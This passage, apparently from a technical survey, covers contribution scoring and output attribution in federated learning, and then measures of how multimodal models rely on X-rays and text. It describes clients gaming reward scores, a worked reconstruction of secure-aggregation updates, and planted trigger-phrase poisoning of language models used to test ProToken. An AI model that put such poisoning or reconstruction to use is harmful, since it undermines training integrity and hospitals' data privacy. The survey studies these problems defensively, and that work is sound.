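Pejo and colleagues also designed two attacks in which a client sends a crafted update instead of an honest one. One raises the attacker's own score, and the other lowers a chosen rival's. Both worked in various scenarios. These attacks can make the server reward the wrong client even when it computes every score correctly. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues allowed only for a different kind of dishonesty, false reports.

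A client can also gain by registering twice. In the duplicates case, two identical clients receive 0.10 each. If the first one joins under two names, there are three identical clients, and both the Shapley value and Fair-Private give each of them 0.067. The first client then receives 0.133 in total without adding any data. Hospitals can prevent this by checking who joins, but this is harder in an open federation of phones or small companies.

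Even an honestly computed score depends on what the federation chooses to measure. In *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo (2026) scored the same clients on their contribution to four properties of the model: accuracy, equal treatment of a protected group, stability under random noise in the input, and resistance to inputs altered by an attacker. He used separate models for photographs, film reviews and census records, with 4 or 20 clients. The four scores were largely uncorrelated, and some clients that improved accuracy made another property worse. A hospital that contributes little to average accuracy might therefore help keep the model fair to older patients. The federation has to decide whether to reward such contributions before it computes any scores.

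### Tracing one output to a client

A high contribution score doesn't make a client responsible for a particular diagnosis. To trace single outputs, Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023), in *TraceFL*, use the fact that federated averaging is linear. A neuron multiplies its inputs by a list of weights and adds up the results. Let $\mathbf h$ be the inputs, $\mathbf w_k$ the neuron's weights in client $k$'s version of the model, and $p_k$ that client's share in the average. The shared model's neuron then computes

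$$\Bigl(\sum_k p_k\mathbf w_k\Bigr)\cdot\mathbf h=\sum_k p_k\,(\mathbf w_k\cdot\mathbf h),$$

which is an exact sum of one term per client.

Suppose a neuron has inputs of 2 and 1, and its weights are (0.9, 0.1) at hospital A, (0.1, 0.2) at B and (0.2, 0.4) at C. The hospitals' versions of the neuron give 1.9, 0.4 and 0.8. Multiplying these by each hospital's share of the patients (0.2, 0.3 and 0.5) gives terms of 0.38, 0.12 and 0.40, which sum to 0.90. The averaged weights, 0.31 and 0.28, give the same 0.90. Hospital A's version has the largest output, but C has the largest term because it has more patients.

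Most neurons have little to do with any given prediction. TraceFL therefore multiplies each term by the gradient of the prediction $y$ with respect to the neuron's output $o_n$, which measures how much $y$ would change if that output changed slightly. Client $k$'s total over all neurons is

$$T_k=\sum_n b_n\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial o_n}\;p_k\,(\mathbf w_{k,n}\cdot\mathbf h_n),$$

where $b_n$ gives later layers more influence than earlier ones. A final step turns the totals into positive scores that sum to 1, and TraceFL names the client with the highest score.

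Only the split inside each neuron is exact. The inputs $\mathbf h_n$ come from earlier layers, which all the clients shaped together, and the gradient describes only small changes. The researchers also chose the factor $b_n$ by judgement. The final scores are therefore useful for ranking suspect clients, but they don't measure each client's share of responsibility.

TraceFL also credits clients for the starting model that they all received, because each client's weights include it. A client that changed nothing still gets credit for $p_k$ of what that model already did. In the three-hospital federation, C has no X-rays and returns the image encoder unchanged. If the server averages that encoder over all three hospitals, TraceFL would credit C with half of what the encoder could do before the round began. Applying the same split to the updates alone would avoid this but would still ignore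 earlier rounds.

Gill and colleagues tested TraceFL on image and text classifiers, with ten clients taking part in most rounds. For 99% of correct predictions, TraceFL identified a client that had trained on examples with the predicted label. This test was easy because any such client counted as a correct answer, and there might have been several among the ten.

In a harder test, one of ten clients trained on mislabeled examples, and TraceFL had to identify that client from the shared model's mistakes. It succeeded in 99.3% of cases on average across 18 settings. FedDebug, an earlier method that looks for clients whose neurons respond unusually, succeeded in 32% of cases on the image tasks.

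TraceFL also kept its accuracy when the researchers added noise for differential privacy. They report the noise levels but not $\varepsilon$. At two of the three levels, the model still classified more than 97% of examples correctly, so the results give little evidence that TraceFL would stay accurate under noise strong enough to hide a whole hospital's data.

### Tracing generated text

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. *ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) extends the neuron method to language models. With five clients and a model of a billion parameters, tracing every neuron for a 100-token answer would take about 500 billion calculations, so ProToken examines only two layers in each of the network's last few blocks, where task-specific knowledge tends to concentrate.

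For each token, ProToken feeds the shared model's inputs into client $i$'s version of a layer $\ell$, which gives an output $\mathbf h_i^{\ell}$. It then measures how far this output points in the direction that makes the chosen token more likely:

$$P_i=\sum_{\text{tokens}}\;\sum_{\ell}\;\mathbf h_i^{\ell}\cdot\frac{\partial\,\text{score of the token}}{\partial\,\mathbf h^{\ell}}$$

Here $\mathbf h^{\ell}$ is the shared model's output at that layer. The formula leaves out the client's share $p_i$. This made no difference in the experiments, where all clients had the same number of examples, but with hospitals of different sizes it would overstate the influence of the small ones.

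Much of a language model's knowledge predates federated training, so nobody can normally say which client is responsible for a sentence. To create cases with a known answer, the researchers had two of six clients train on examples in which a nonsense phrase led to a fixed refusal. When the shared model gave that refusal, ProToken's attribution counted as correct if it identified either of those two clients.

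ProToken was right 98.6% of the time on average across four small language models and four subjects, although some individual results early in training were as low as 40%. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. With 55 clients, 25 of which had the planted examples, ProToken was right 92% of the time on one model and 95% on another, while guessing would be right somewhat less than half the time.

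Accuracy depends mostly on the gradient. When the researchers used one layer at a time, accuracy averaged 66% with the gradient and 36% without it, which is barely better than guessing.

These tests show that ProToken can trace a strange, repeated behaviour to the few clients that introduced it, but not that it can divide credit for an ordinary medical answer that draws on every hospital's notes and the model's earlier training. TraceFL's test with false labels has the same limit.

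Both methods need each client's model in plain form, because secure aggregation hides the terms they measure. A hospital could compute its own term, but the others couldn't check it. Sending plain models to the server instead would expose the radiology reports to reconstruction.

### Finding out who trained on a dataset

Some publishers mark their documents so that they can detect unlicensed training. They can rewrite the text with a language model that slightly favours a secret list of words, and a model trained on the rewritten text picks up the same preference. They can also insert invented facts, such as the designer of a fictitious clothing brand, and later ask the model about them.

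In a federation, such a test can show that a client used the documents, but not which one. *FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) aims to identify the client while keeping secure aggregation in place. It assumes that the server may request the sum of updates for any subset of clients above a minimum size, which was five in the main experiment.

To estimate client $i$'s update, the server requests $M$ sums that include the client together with $N$ random others, and $M$ sums that contain $N$ random others without it. It subtracts the average of the second group from the average of the first:

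$$\widehat{\Delta}_i=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}S(U_m)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}S(V_m)=\Delta_i+\sum_{j\ne i}a_j\Delta_j$$

Here $S(U_m)$ and $S(V_m)$ are the sums with and without client $i$, and $\Delta_i$ is its true update. The coefficient $a_j$ is the difference between how often client $j$ appeared in the two groups. Because $a_j$ averages zero over random draws, the estimate is correct on average, and a larger $M$ makes it more precise.

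The server passes the estimate to the publisher, who holds the secret key for the watermark. The publisher computes the shared model's watermark score with the estimated update added, then subtracts the score without it. The subtraction is needed because the shared model already carries traces of the watermark after the first round. Testing only the model with the update added wrongly flagged between 57% and 71% of innocent clients, even when the true updates were used.

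One round gives a weak signal, so the publisher adds up the differences $z_i^{(t)}$ over $T$ rounds and divides by $\sqrt T$:

$$Z_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}z_i^{(t)}$$

In one experiment, the average difference per round stayed above 3.3 for guilty clients and within 1.2 of zero for innocent ones. Over five rounds, this gives a $Z_i$ of at least 7.4 for guilty clients and at most 2.7 for innocent ones, so the threshold of 4 separates the two groups.

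Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with three billion parameters across ten clients, three of which used marked documents for a fifth of their data. FedAttr identified all three and flagged none of the other seven, with both kinds of watermark and two ways of combining updates. It added 32 minutes to 8.5 hours of training, or 6.3%. Each combination had three runs, so the false-positive rate of 0% means that none of 21 results for clients without marked documents crossed the threshold.

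The method was less accurate when clients' data differed. At $\alpha=0.1$, a severe imbalance, it identified only 67% of the responsible clients after five rounds, though its results were perfect again after ten. At $\alpha=0.05$, it also wrongly flagged 11% of the clients that were not responsible. Data from hospitals that specialise in different diseases might be closer to these cases than to the even split in the main test. When marked documents made up only 5% of a client's data, the average score was 4.74, just above the threshold of 4.

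### Whether FedAttr keeps updates hidden

FedAttr works by estimating the update that secure aggregation is supposed to hide. Zhang and colleagues argue that the estimate is too noisy to reveal much, and prove a limit on how much information it carries about the true update. The limit shrinks as the subsets grow.

This limit is loose with the settings of the main experiment. The noise from other clients has on average 0.89 times the variance of a single client's update, so the estimate contains about as much signal as noise. The main term of the limit allows about 0.85 bits for each independent direction in which the updates vary, and an update has 24 million parameters. The proof also assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution.

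A more serious gap is that the theorem covers one estimate at a time, while the server holds all the sums behind all the estimates. Suppose a fourth hospital, D, joins the first three, and the updates for one parameter are 4, −3, 5 and 2. The server requests the sum for every group of three:

- A, B and C: 6
- A, B and D: 3
- A, C and D: 11
- B, C and D: 4

Each hospital appears in three of the four groups, so the server adds the four sums to get 24 and divides by 3 to get the total, 8. Subtracting each group's sum from 8 gives the missing hospital's update: 2 for D, 5 for C, −3 for B and 4 for A. The server has recovered all four updates exactly, even though every request covered three hospitals.

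FedAttr makes it easy to recover individual clients' updates. In the main experiment, the server requests 100 sums per round from ten clients. Ten independent sums are enough to solve for ten updates, and the sums over 100 random subsets will almost certainly include ten independent ones. An honest-but-curious server, which Zhang and colleagues assume, could do this calculation afterwards without departing from the protocol. A publisher who received all ten estimates and learned which subsets the server had used could usually do the same.

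A minimum group size doesn't prevent this. The federation would have to limit the number of different sums, or compute the estimates inside trusted hardware that releases only the watermark scores. Otherwise FedAttr gives no more protection than sending the server plain updates. A federation of three hospitals can't use FedAttr in any case, because under its rules each sum that excludes the target would contain only one hospital's update.

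Federated Group Testing (FedGT) takes a related approach to finding malicious clients. As Jaramillo Velez and colleagues describe it, the server learns the sums for overlapping groups of clients, so each client is hidden among fewer others. Quality Inference needs no extra sums, but it relies on the random selection of clients in each round, so it doesn't work in a federation where every hospital takes part in every round. Neither method satisfies the fairness axioms, so their results are better suited to finding bad clients than to dividing rewards.

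### What changes with several modalities

None of the experiments with these methods used a multimodal model. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues used only images, ProToken and FedAttr used only text, and the others tested images and text in separate models. The neuron method should carry over to multimodal models most easily, since its algebra holds for any layer that the server averages, and it could be split by modality. The accuracy scores are less likely to carry over, because modalities can make clients depend on one another in ways that the visible coalitions don't reveal.

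Suppose two hospitals hold only X-rays and two hold only reports, and the model gains 0.2 in accuracy once it has learned from at least one hospital of each kind. Adding any single hospital to the starting model gains 0. Removing any one from the full group doesn't lower accuracy either, because another hospital has the same modality. Leave-One-Out is therefore 0 for all four, and so is $\alpha$, so Fair-Private divides zero by zero. The Shapley value would give each hospital 0.05, because it also counts pairs of one X-ray hospital and one report hospital, but secure aggregation hides those pairs.

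Jaramillo Velez and colleagues propose using only one half of $\alpha$ when the denominator is zero, since they consider it highly unlikely that both halves sum to zero, but here both do. In a real federation the values would rarely be exactly zero, but Fair-Private would still divide one small, noisy number by another, and the hospitals' shares could swing widely from round to round. Everybody-Else would give the correct 0.05 each, though mainly because it pulls all scores towards an equal split.

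## How much a model relies on each modality

Suppose a single auditor has full access to the finished pneumonia model and has both an X-ray and a report for each of a few hundred patients. The auditor can run the model with either modality missing, inspect its internals, or train new models for comparison. Even then, several reasonable definitions of how much the model relies on X-rays can lead to opposite conclusions. Researchers developed the measures below on models trained in one place, and none of the results come from federated training.

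### Cooperation and duplication

Most measures for two modalities start from four numbers: the accuracy $v$ with neither modality, with each one alone, and with both. For modality 1, they give

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{gain alone:}\quad & a_1=v(1)-v(\emptyset)\\
\text{loss when removed:}\quad & r_1=v(12)-v(2)\\
\text{Shapley value:}\quad & \phi_1=\tfrac12(a_1+r_1)\\
\text{interaction:}\quad & I=v(12)-v(1)-v(2)+v(\emptyset)=r_1-a_1
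\end{aligned}$$

Two tiny datasets show how these measures differ. In both, each modality is a single random bit. In the first dataset, the label is the exclusive-or of the bits (1 if they differ, 0 if they match), so one bit alone doesn't help predict it. In the second, both bits equal the label, so either one is enough to predict it.

| | Exclusive-or | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with neither bit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
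| Accuracy with the first bit only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy with the second bit only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy with both bits | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from one bit alone | 0 | 0.5 |
| Loss when one bit is removed | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each bit | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Interaction | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The Shapley values are the same in both datasets, although predicting the label requires both bits in the exclusive-or case and only one, whichever it is, in the copy case. An auditor who saw only these values could not tell whether losing the X-rays would leave accuracy at 1, as in the copy case, or reduce the model to guessing, as in the exclusive-or case.

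*BalanceBenchmark* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 training methods meant to stop one modality from dominating a model. It measures imbalance as the difference between the two modalities' Shapley values, which is zero when both contribute equally. It also finds that better balance doesn't guarantee better accuracy.

With two modalities, a report can give how much each one improves performance on its own and how much performance drops when it is removed. These two numbers contain the same information as the Shapley value and the interaction, and are easier to understand.

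In a model with three modalities, one with a low Shapley value can still be useful in combination with the others. In one task tested with *Lluna* (2026), a system that combines single-modality models, subtitles had an average Shapley value slightly below zero (−0.007). Their interactions with sound and with video were both positive (about 0.029), so subtitles were more useful with either one than without it.

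### The share that comes from interaction

InterSHAP, a measure by Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, replaces accuracy with the model's output, such as the probability it gives to its predicted diagnosis. For two modalities, their formula simplifies to

$$\text{InterSHAP}=\frac{|I|}{|a_1|+|a_2|+|I|},$$

where $a_1$, $a_2$ and $I$ are averages over the test records.

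If the outputs equal the accuracies in the table, the exclusive-or case scores 100%. The copy case scores 33%, because the absolute values remove the minus sign from its interaction. Wenderoth and colleagues got similar results in experiments, where a network trained on synthetic exclusive-or data scored 98.0% and one trained on data with the same information in both modalities scored 38.6%. A score of 38.6% could therefore come from moderate cooperation or heavy duplication between modalities, and only the sign of $I$ can distinguish them.

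The scores are harder to interpret with more modalities. On the exclusive-or data, they fell to 88.8% with three modalities and 64.1% with four. Wenderoth and colleagues think this happened mainly because their datasets with more modalities required less interaction between modalities and the networks learned those datasets less well. But they could not rule out that the scores also fell because InterSHAP counts only interactions between pairs of modalities.

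Clinical models seem to mostly add up the separate contributions of their modalities. On intensive-care records, which combined hourly measurements with fixed facts such as age, the interaction between modalities, measured by InterSHAP, was between 1.2% and 12.3%. In models that identify blood-forming cells from RNA and proteins, it averaged below 2%, but for the rarest cell type (97 of 7,132 cells), it accounted for most of the predicted probability.

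A model can have a low InterSHAP score even when combining modalities would help. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *MSCR*, added a training objective that rewards a model for beating the average of its single-modality predictions. On an emotion-recognition task, this raised InterSHAP from 5.2% to 10.3% with the same architecture, and accuracy rose from 85.1% to 86.4%. The original training had apparently missed some useful interactions between modalities.

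### Influence on the output and on correctness

A modality can change a model's outputs without making them more accurate. Wenderoth and colleagues trained a network on random data with nothing to learn, and it scored 57.8% on InterSHAP. *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (2020) introduced EMAP, which tests whether interactions improve accuracy. It compares the model's accuracy with that of an additive approximation of the model. On the random data, the difference in accuracy was close to zero. The 2020 paper also recommends reporting the accuracy of strong single-modality and additive models, so that readers can see what interactions add.

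Accuracy can also miss a modality's influence. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) gives the example of a model that checks whether a caption matches a picture. Shown a dog with a caption about a cat, the model correctly reports a mismatch. If the picture is deleted, it gives the same answer, which is still counted as correct, so the picture appears to have no influence. Accuracy also misses the picture's influence when the model uses the picture but gives a wrong answer, because removing the picture cannot make the answer any less correct.

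MM-SHAP therefore measures influence on the output. It calculates a Shapley value $\phi_j$ for every word and image patch, which can also help explain a single prediction, and reports the text's share of the total:

$$T=\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|+\sum_{j\in\text{image}}|\phi_j|}$$

Different measures give different estimates of how much LXMERT, a model that answers questions about pictures, relies on each modality. Its accuracy fell from 72.5% with both inputs to 31% without the picture and 8% without the question, which suggests that it relies more on text. The Perceptual Score, which is calculated by swapping in a picture or question from another record, was also higher for text (41.6) than for pictures (32.5). Measured with MM-SHAP, however, the two were nearly balanced, with text accounting for 51.5%.

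Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the deletion result reflects the task more than the model, since a question that begins "How many" already narrows the answer to a number. The task also affects MM-SHAP. When LXMERT checked captions against pictures, the text's share was 35.5% for matching captions and 62.8% for mismatched ones. A single reliance score for a model therefore means little without the task and data it was measured on.

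MM-SHAP can also exaggerate a modality's influence. If two image patches have values of +0.3 and −0.3, they cancel in the output, but MM-SHAP counts them as 0.6.

The best measure of reliance depends on the decision it will inform. A radiologist who wants to know what produced a diagnosis needs to measure how much each modality influenced the model's output, while a hospital deciding whether to keep paying for X-rays needs to know how much they affect whether the output is correct.

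### Information in the data

A model may not use all the information in its data. In the copy dataset, a model might learn to use only the first bit. The two bits would then have Shapley values of 0.5 and 0, with no interaction, even though a new model trained only on the second bit would be perfectly accurate. Hiding a modality from a finished model therefore measures how much that model relies on it. To measure what the data contain, one can retrain the model without that modality.

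Real models show similar gaps. In *Merit* (2026), a model that used only brain recordings to decode attention was 0.191 more accurate than the baseline. In a model with four other inputs, the same recordings had a Shapley value of only 0.104. The other inputs may contain some of the same information, or the joint model may have underused the recordings, but we can't determine which from these two numbers.

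Partial information decomposition describes the data in more detail. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023) applied it both to multimodal datasets and to trained models. It divides the information that two modalities $X_1$ and $X_2$ give about a label $Y$ into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=R+U_1+U_2+S$$

$R$ is redundant information, which either modality provides. $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the information unique to the first and second modality, respectively. $S$ is synergistic information, which appears only when both modalities are present.

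To find $S$, consider every possible dataset $q$ in which each modality, taken separately, has the same relationship to the label as in the real dataset $p$. Among these, find the one in which the two modalities together reveal the least about the label. Synergy is the information in the real data beyond that minimum:

$$S=I_p(X_1,X_2;Y)-\min_q I_q(X_1,X_2;Y)$$

In the exclusive-or case, each bit taken separately is unrelated to the label. The same is true if the two bits and the label are independent coin flips, and then the two bits together contain no information about the label. The minimum is therefore zero, and the synergy is 1 bit. In the copy case, each bit must equal the label in every $q$, so the minimum is 1 bit. There is no synergy, and the whole bit is redundant.

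A modality alone provides $R+U_1$ bits of information about the label, and removing it from the pair loses $U_1+S$ bits, where $R$ is redundancy, $U_1$ is the information unique to that modality, and $S$ is synergy. The interaction is therefore $S-R$, which can be zero even when both are large. For example, suppose the label has two bits. In the first dataset, each modality holds one of them. In the second, both modalities hold the first label bit, and the second label bit is the exclusive-or of one extra bit in each modality. In both datasets, either modality alone gives 1 bit and the two together give 2, so every measure based on the four numbers is the same. But all the information in the first dataset is unique, while the second has 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy.

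The decomposition is easy for single bits but hard for images and text, where researchers have to estimate the distributions. In *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025) estimate them by sorting a trained model's internal text, image and output representations into clusters and counting how often the clusters occur together. They then use an iterative algorithm to estimate the four parts of the decomposition. They define modality $i$'s contribution as its share of the unique information, $C_i=U_i/(U_1+U_2)$.

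The text's share ranged from 48.6% to 65.2% across four vision-language models and five benchmarks. The estimated parts matched theory on simple bit datasets, but the final score ignores redundancy and synergy. In the exclusive-or and copy cases, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are both zero, so the score is undefined (zero divided by zero).

The score also changed in unexpected ways when the inputs were damaged. Replacing the text with meaningless filler lowered the text's share only from 57.4% to 52.3%, and adding noise to the image raised the image's share from 42.6% to 44.9%. The score may measure how strongly the model's internal representations respond to a modality, but it is a poor guide to whether the model uses that modality's content.

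### Choosing a reference input

To test a model without its X-ray, an auditor has to replace the X-ray with a substitute, called the reference input. The choice of reference input can completely change the result. Suppose a model outputs the exclusive-or of two bits, and the auditor wants to explain its output of 1 for the record (1, 0).

| Reference | First bit alone | Second bit alone | Interaction |
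|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average over all four possible records | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The model and the record are the same in every row, but the reference determines whether all the credit goes to the first bit, the second bit or their interaction.

The common ways to replace removed inputs all have drawbacks. MM-SHAP blacks out image patches and replaces words with a special symbol. But a black X-ray is unlike anything in the training data, so the model may respond to how unusual the image is.

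An average reference input avoids extreme values but may not resemble any real patient. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) used average features as the reference for brain-tumour patients and checked the results against shuffled and all-zero inputs. This check is worthwhile with any reference input.

An X-ray from another patient is realistic, but it may contradict the report. Chen and colleagues explain that this kind of swap measures unique and synergistic information together. The swap can also mislead in the copy case, because a model that gives both bits equal weight can answer wrongly when they contradict each other, even though it would have answered correctly without the swapped bit.

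Some recent methods hide words and image patches in other ways. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces them with the model's padding symbol, and *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) stops the model from attending to them.

Missing data cause another problem, which *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) calls "phantom attribution". Hospital C has no X-rays, so the model might fill the gap with average image features. If the auditor uses a black image as the reference, those features can receive credit for a diagnosis even though nobody took an X-ray. Using the same average as the reference would correctly give the missing X-ray no credit. Hospitals that each use their own average could also get different scores from the same model.

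### Counterfactual references

A counterfactual reference is a record edited so that the model's prediction changes. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such references in counterfactual modality attribution (CMA). Generative models propose changes to the image and text, and the classifier's scores guide the search. CMA keeps edits that are close to the original record and that change the predicted class even after small random alterations to the image.

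CMA then tests the four combinations of original and edited inputs. It measures the log-odds of the original prediction, $\ell=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives it. Let $\Phi_I$ and $\Phi_T$ be the changes from restoring only the original image or only the original text, and let $\Phi_{IT}$ be the interaction. For a record $x$ and $R$ edited versions $x'_1,\dots,x'_R$,

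$$\Phi_I+\Phi_T+\Phi_{IT}=\ell(x)-\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\ell(x'_r)$$

The three terms add up exactly to the change in the score whichever reference is used, so an exact sum isn't evidence that the reference was a good one.

Suppose the log-odds of pneumonia are 2 for the original record, 1 when only the report is edited, −1.5 when only the X-ray is edited, and −1 when both are edited. Then $\Phi_I=2$, $\Phi_T=-0.5$ and $\Phi_{IT}=1.5$, which add up to 3. As shares of the sum of their absolute values, these are 50%, 12.5% and 37.5%. The shares don't show that the original report alone lowered the log-odds of pneumonia.

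For two modalities, CMA's three terms have the same formulas as InterSHAP's, so the methods differ mainly in their reference and in the output they measure. The two methods gave almost identical results in tests on coloured digits paired with text. One classifier needed only the image and another only the text, and both methods identified the right modality for all 100 inputs to each classifier. MM-SHAP did so for 97% of inputs to the text classifier but only 28% of those to the image classifier.

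Hasić and colleagues also tested CMA on a classifier they trained on 2,182 chest X-ray studies. They added a hospital marker to the image in 6% of these studies as a false clue that the patient was abnormal. The text had 71.7% of the influence in ordinary cases, but the image had 77.7% when the model followed the marker. CMA flags records with an unusual pattern of influence, and both it and InterSHAP separated the two groups perfectly. CMA's advantage was that its edits also located the false clue, with the edited area closely overlapping the marker (0.84 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match).

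The test was small, with at most ten chest X-ray cases in each group. It also used a rare marker, which is easy to recognise as unusual. If a model relied on a false clue for most patients, such as the image sources in Debnath and colleagues' simulated federation, that reliance would look normal. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that CMA can miss common shortcuts.

CMA needs only the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, so it also works on commercial models. On 47 dermatology cases, the text's share rose from 29.8% for the shortest case descriptions to 52.7% for the longest. The model may rely more on text when there is more of it, but the short and long descriptions were of different patients, so other differences between the cases may have contributed.

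Counterfactual references can also hide interactions between modalities. For the exclusive-or record (1, 0), the smallest edits that change the output are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and each changes only one bit. Averaging over both gives each bit 0.5 and the interaction zero, although neither bit alone determines the output. CMA gives an interaction of zero whenever each edit changes only one modality. A low interaction term may therefore result from the search for small edits rather than from how the model works.

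The search takes 45 to 71 seconds per record on one graphics processor, or about four to six hours for 300 patients. This is practical for an audit but too slow to run with every diagnosis.

### How certain the scores are

Modality scores are usually single numbers, although they can vary a lot between patients. In *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*, Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026) calculate a range for each patient. They train a separate model for every combination of modalities on half the data, so their scores measure how much information each modality's data contains rather than how much one finished model relies on it.

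For each patient in the other half, the method calculates how much each modality reduces the prediction error, averaged as in the Shapley value. It then estimates how the low and high ends of these scores vary with patients' characteristics, which gives an interval for a new patient. For 90% intervals, a theorem guarantees that the new patient's score falls inside with a probability of at least 90% minus a correction for the smoothing used in the fit. Hospital A's 200 patients would be split into 100 for training and 100 for setting the intervals.

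Chandy and colleagues applied the method to 557 people in an Alzheimer's disease study, using three kinds of brain measurement to predict a cognitive score. They also tested whether each measurement helped in different subgroups. For brain structure measured by MRI, the p-value was 0.0002 for women and 1.00 for men. Because the test was one-sided, the p-value of 1.00 means that the estimated contribution for men was clearly below zero.

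These p-values probably overstate the certainty. The test treats the fitted scores of about 175 patients as independent measurements, but the scores all come from one fitted curve, so an error in the curve can affect all of them. This may explain p-values as small as $10^{-14}$ from so few patients.

The intervals also show only how scores vary between patients for one set of trained models. Training the models again could change all the scores. Accuracy varied widely between repeat runs in Debnath and colleagues' experiments, and reliance on a modality might vary as much. An auditor can check this only by training the model several times and comparing the scores.

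## Explaining how a model combines modalities

A modality total can show that the pneumonia model relies on both X-rays and reports, but not which word it connects with which part of the image. Suppose an X-ray has a shadow in each lung, and the report mentions an old scar on the left. The model should use the word "scar" to discount only the left shadow. To check this, the auditor has to examine pairs of features, one from each modality. The experiments below all used models trained in one place, and most used everyday photographs.

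### What saliency and attention maps leave out

A saliency map scores how important each image patch and each word is to the output, but it doesn't show which of them work together. For example, one model might add one point when a left shadow appears with the word "left", and one point when a right shadow appears with "right". A second model might add one point for a left shadow with "right", and one point for a right shadow with "left". When all four features are present, both models score 2 and every feature has a Shapley value of 0.5. The two saliency maps are identical, even though the second model pairs each shadow with the word for the wrong side of the patient.

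In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) tested this weakness on CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image. They combined four photographs into one image and checked whether an explanation linked each named object to its own photograph. A random explanation would score 0.25 and a perfect one 1. Shapley values for single features scored 0.70 when the caption named one object and 0.37 when it named four. With four objects, methods that score pairs of features got between 0.81 and 0.92. The test assumes that CLIP links the words to the right photographs, so CLIP's own mistakes would also lower the scores.

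Attention maps give an incomplete record of how words and patches interact. In a transformer, attention weights set how much each word or patch takes from the others, but the effect also depends on the signal it takes. A weight of 0.9 on a signal of size 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a signal of size 5 contributes 0.5. *Tracing the Evidence* therefore measures how strongly each signal pushes the receiving word or patch in the direction it moved.

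A large contribution from an image patch doesn't establish that the patch interacts with a word, because the model may just add the patch's information to the word's. A lack of attention between modalities doesn't rule out an interaction either. In a model with separate encoders, the fusion module can still make the effect of a word depend on the image.

### MultiSHAP step by step

*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) scores every pair of one image patch and one word. It treats the patches and words of a single record as players in a cooperative game. A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 32-by-32-pixel squares gives 49 patches.

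The method picks a random group $S$ of players to leave visible. It blacks out the other patches and replaces the other words with a mask symbol. For a hidden patch $i$ and a hidden word $j$, it then calculates the same interaction as for two whole modalities, using the model's score $v$ with the features in $S$ visible:

$$\Delta_{ij}(S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)$$

For example, if the pneumonia score is 0.2 with neither restored, 0.5 with only the patch restored, 0.4 with only the word restored, and 1.1 with both restored, the interaction is 0.4.

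Because this number can change with the other visible features, the method averages it over many groups. With $n$ players in total, the Shapley interaction index is

$$\Phi_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S).$$

The weights sum to 1, with an equal share for each group size. Wang and Wang's printed formula gives values half as large, which doesn't affect comparisons between pairs. The resulting matrix has a row for each patch and a column for each word. A positive entry means that the patch and word have more effect together than separately, and a negative entry means that they overlap or conflict. For the left-and-right models above, the first model's matrix has a 1 for each matching pair and a 0 for each crossed pair, and the second model's has the reverse.

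An exact calculation for 49 patches and 10 words would need $2^{57}$ groups for each pair, so MultiSHAP samples up to 128 groups. Its published algorithm draws them uniformly from all possible groups, so any given pair is hidden in only about a quarter of them, which leaves about 32 measurements per pair. Nearly all of these groups also show about half the patches and words, whereas the Shapley formula gives every group size the same total weight, from nearly empty to nearly full. Wang and Wang say they balance the group sizes, but the algorithm omits this step.

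On a laptop, the calculation took 17.5 seconds per record with 32 groups and 70 seconds with 128. With 128 groups, running it for Hospital A's 200 patients would take about four hours if their texts were as short as the questions in the experiment. The time grows in proportion to the number of words, so reports ten times as long would take about 39 hours.

Wang and Wang applied the method to models that answer questions about photographs, match images with captions, or diagnose rare genetic diseases from faces. In one correct diagnosis of Cornelia de Lange syndrome, the question interacted positively with the eyes and the groove above the upper lip, where the syndrome has visible signs. When a model wrongly said that a white bottle top was orange, the heatmap showed positive interactions with colourful objects elsewhere in the refrigerator.

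The explanation of that error depends on which score the method used. Wang and Wang describe $v$ both as the score of the predicted answer and as the score of the correct one. If $v$ was the score for "orange", the colourful objects helped cause the mistake, but if it was the score for "white", they made the mistake less likely.

MultiSHAP summarises each record with a synergy ratio, which is the sum of the positive interactions divided by the sum of all absolute interactions. This ratio is a poor guide to correctness. Among the six example answers, the highest ratio (0.62) belonged to a wrong answer and the lowest (0.41) to a right one. The averages for four datasets were between 0.52 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 that random errors around zero would produce. Across three genetic syndromes, the ratio was higher when the syndrome was easier to recognise from the face, falling from 0.61 for the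 most distinctive to 0.54 for the least, but three groups are too few to establish a pattern.

Wang and Wang judged the heatmaps mainly by whether they made sense. They did not remove the highest-scoring pairs to see whether the model's answer changed.

### Deletion and insertion tests

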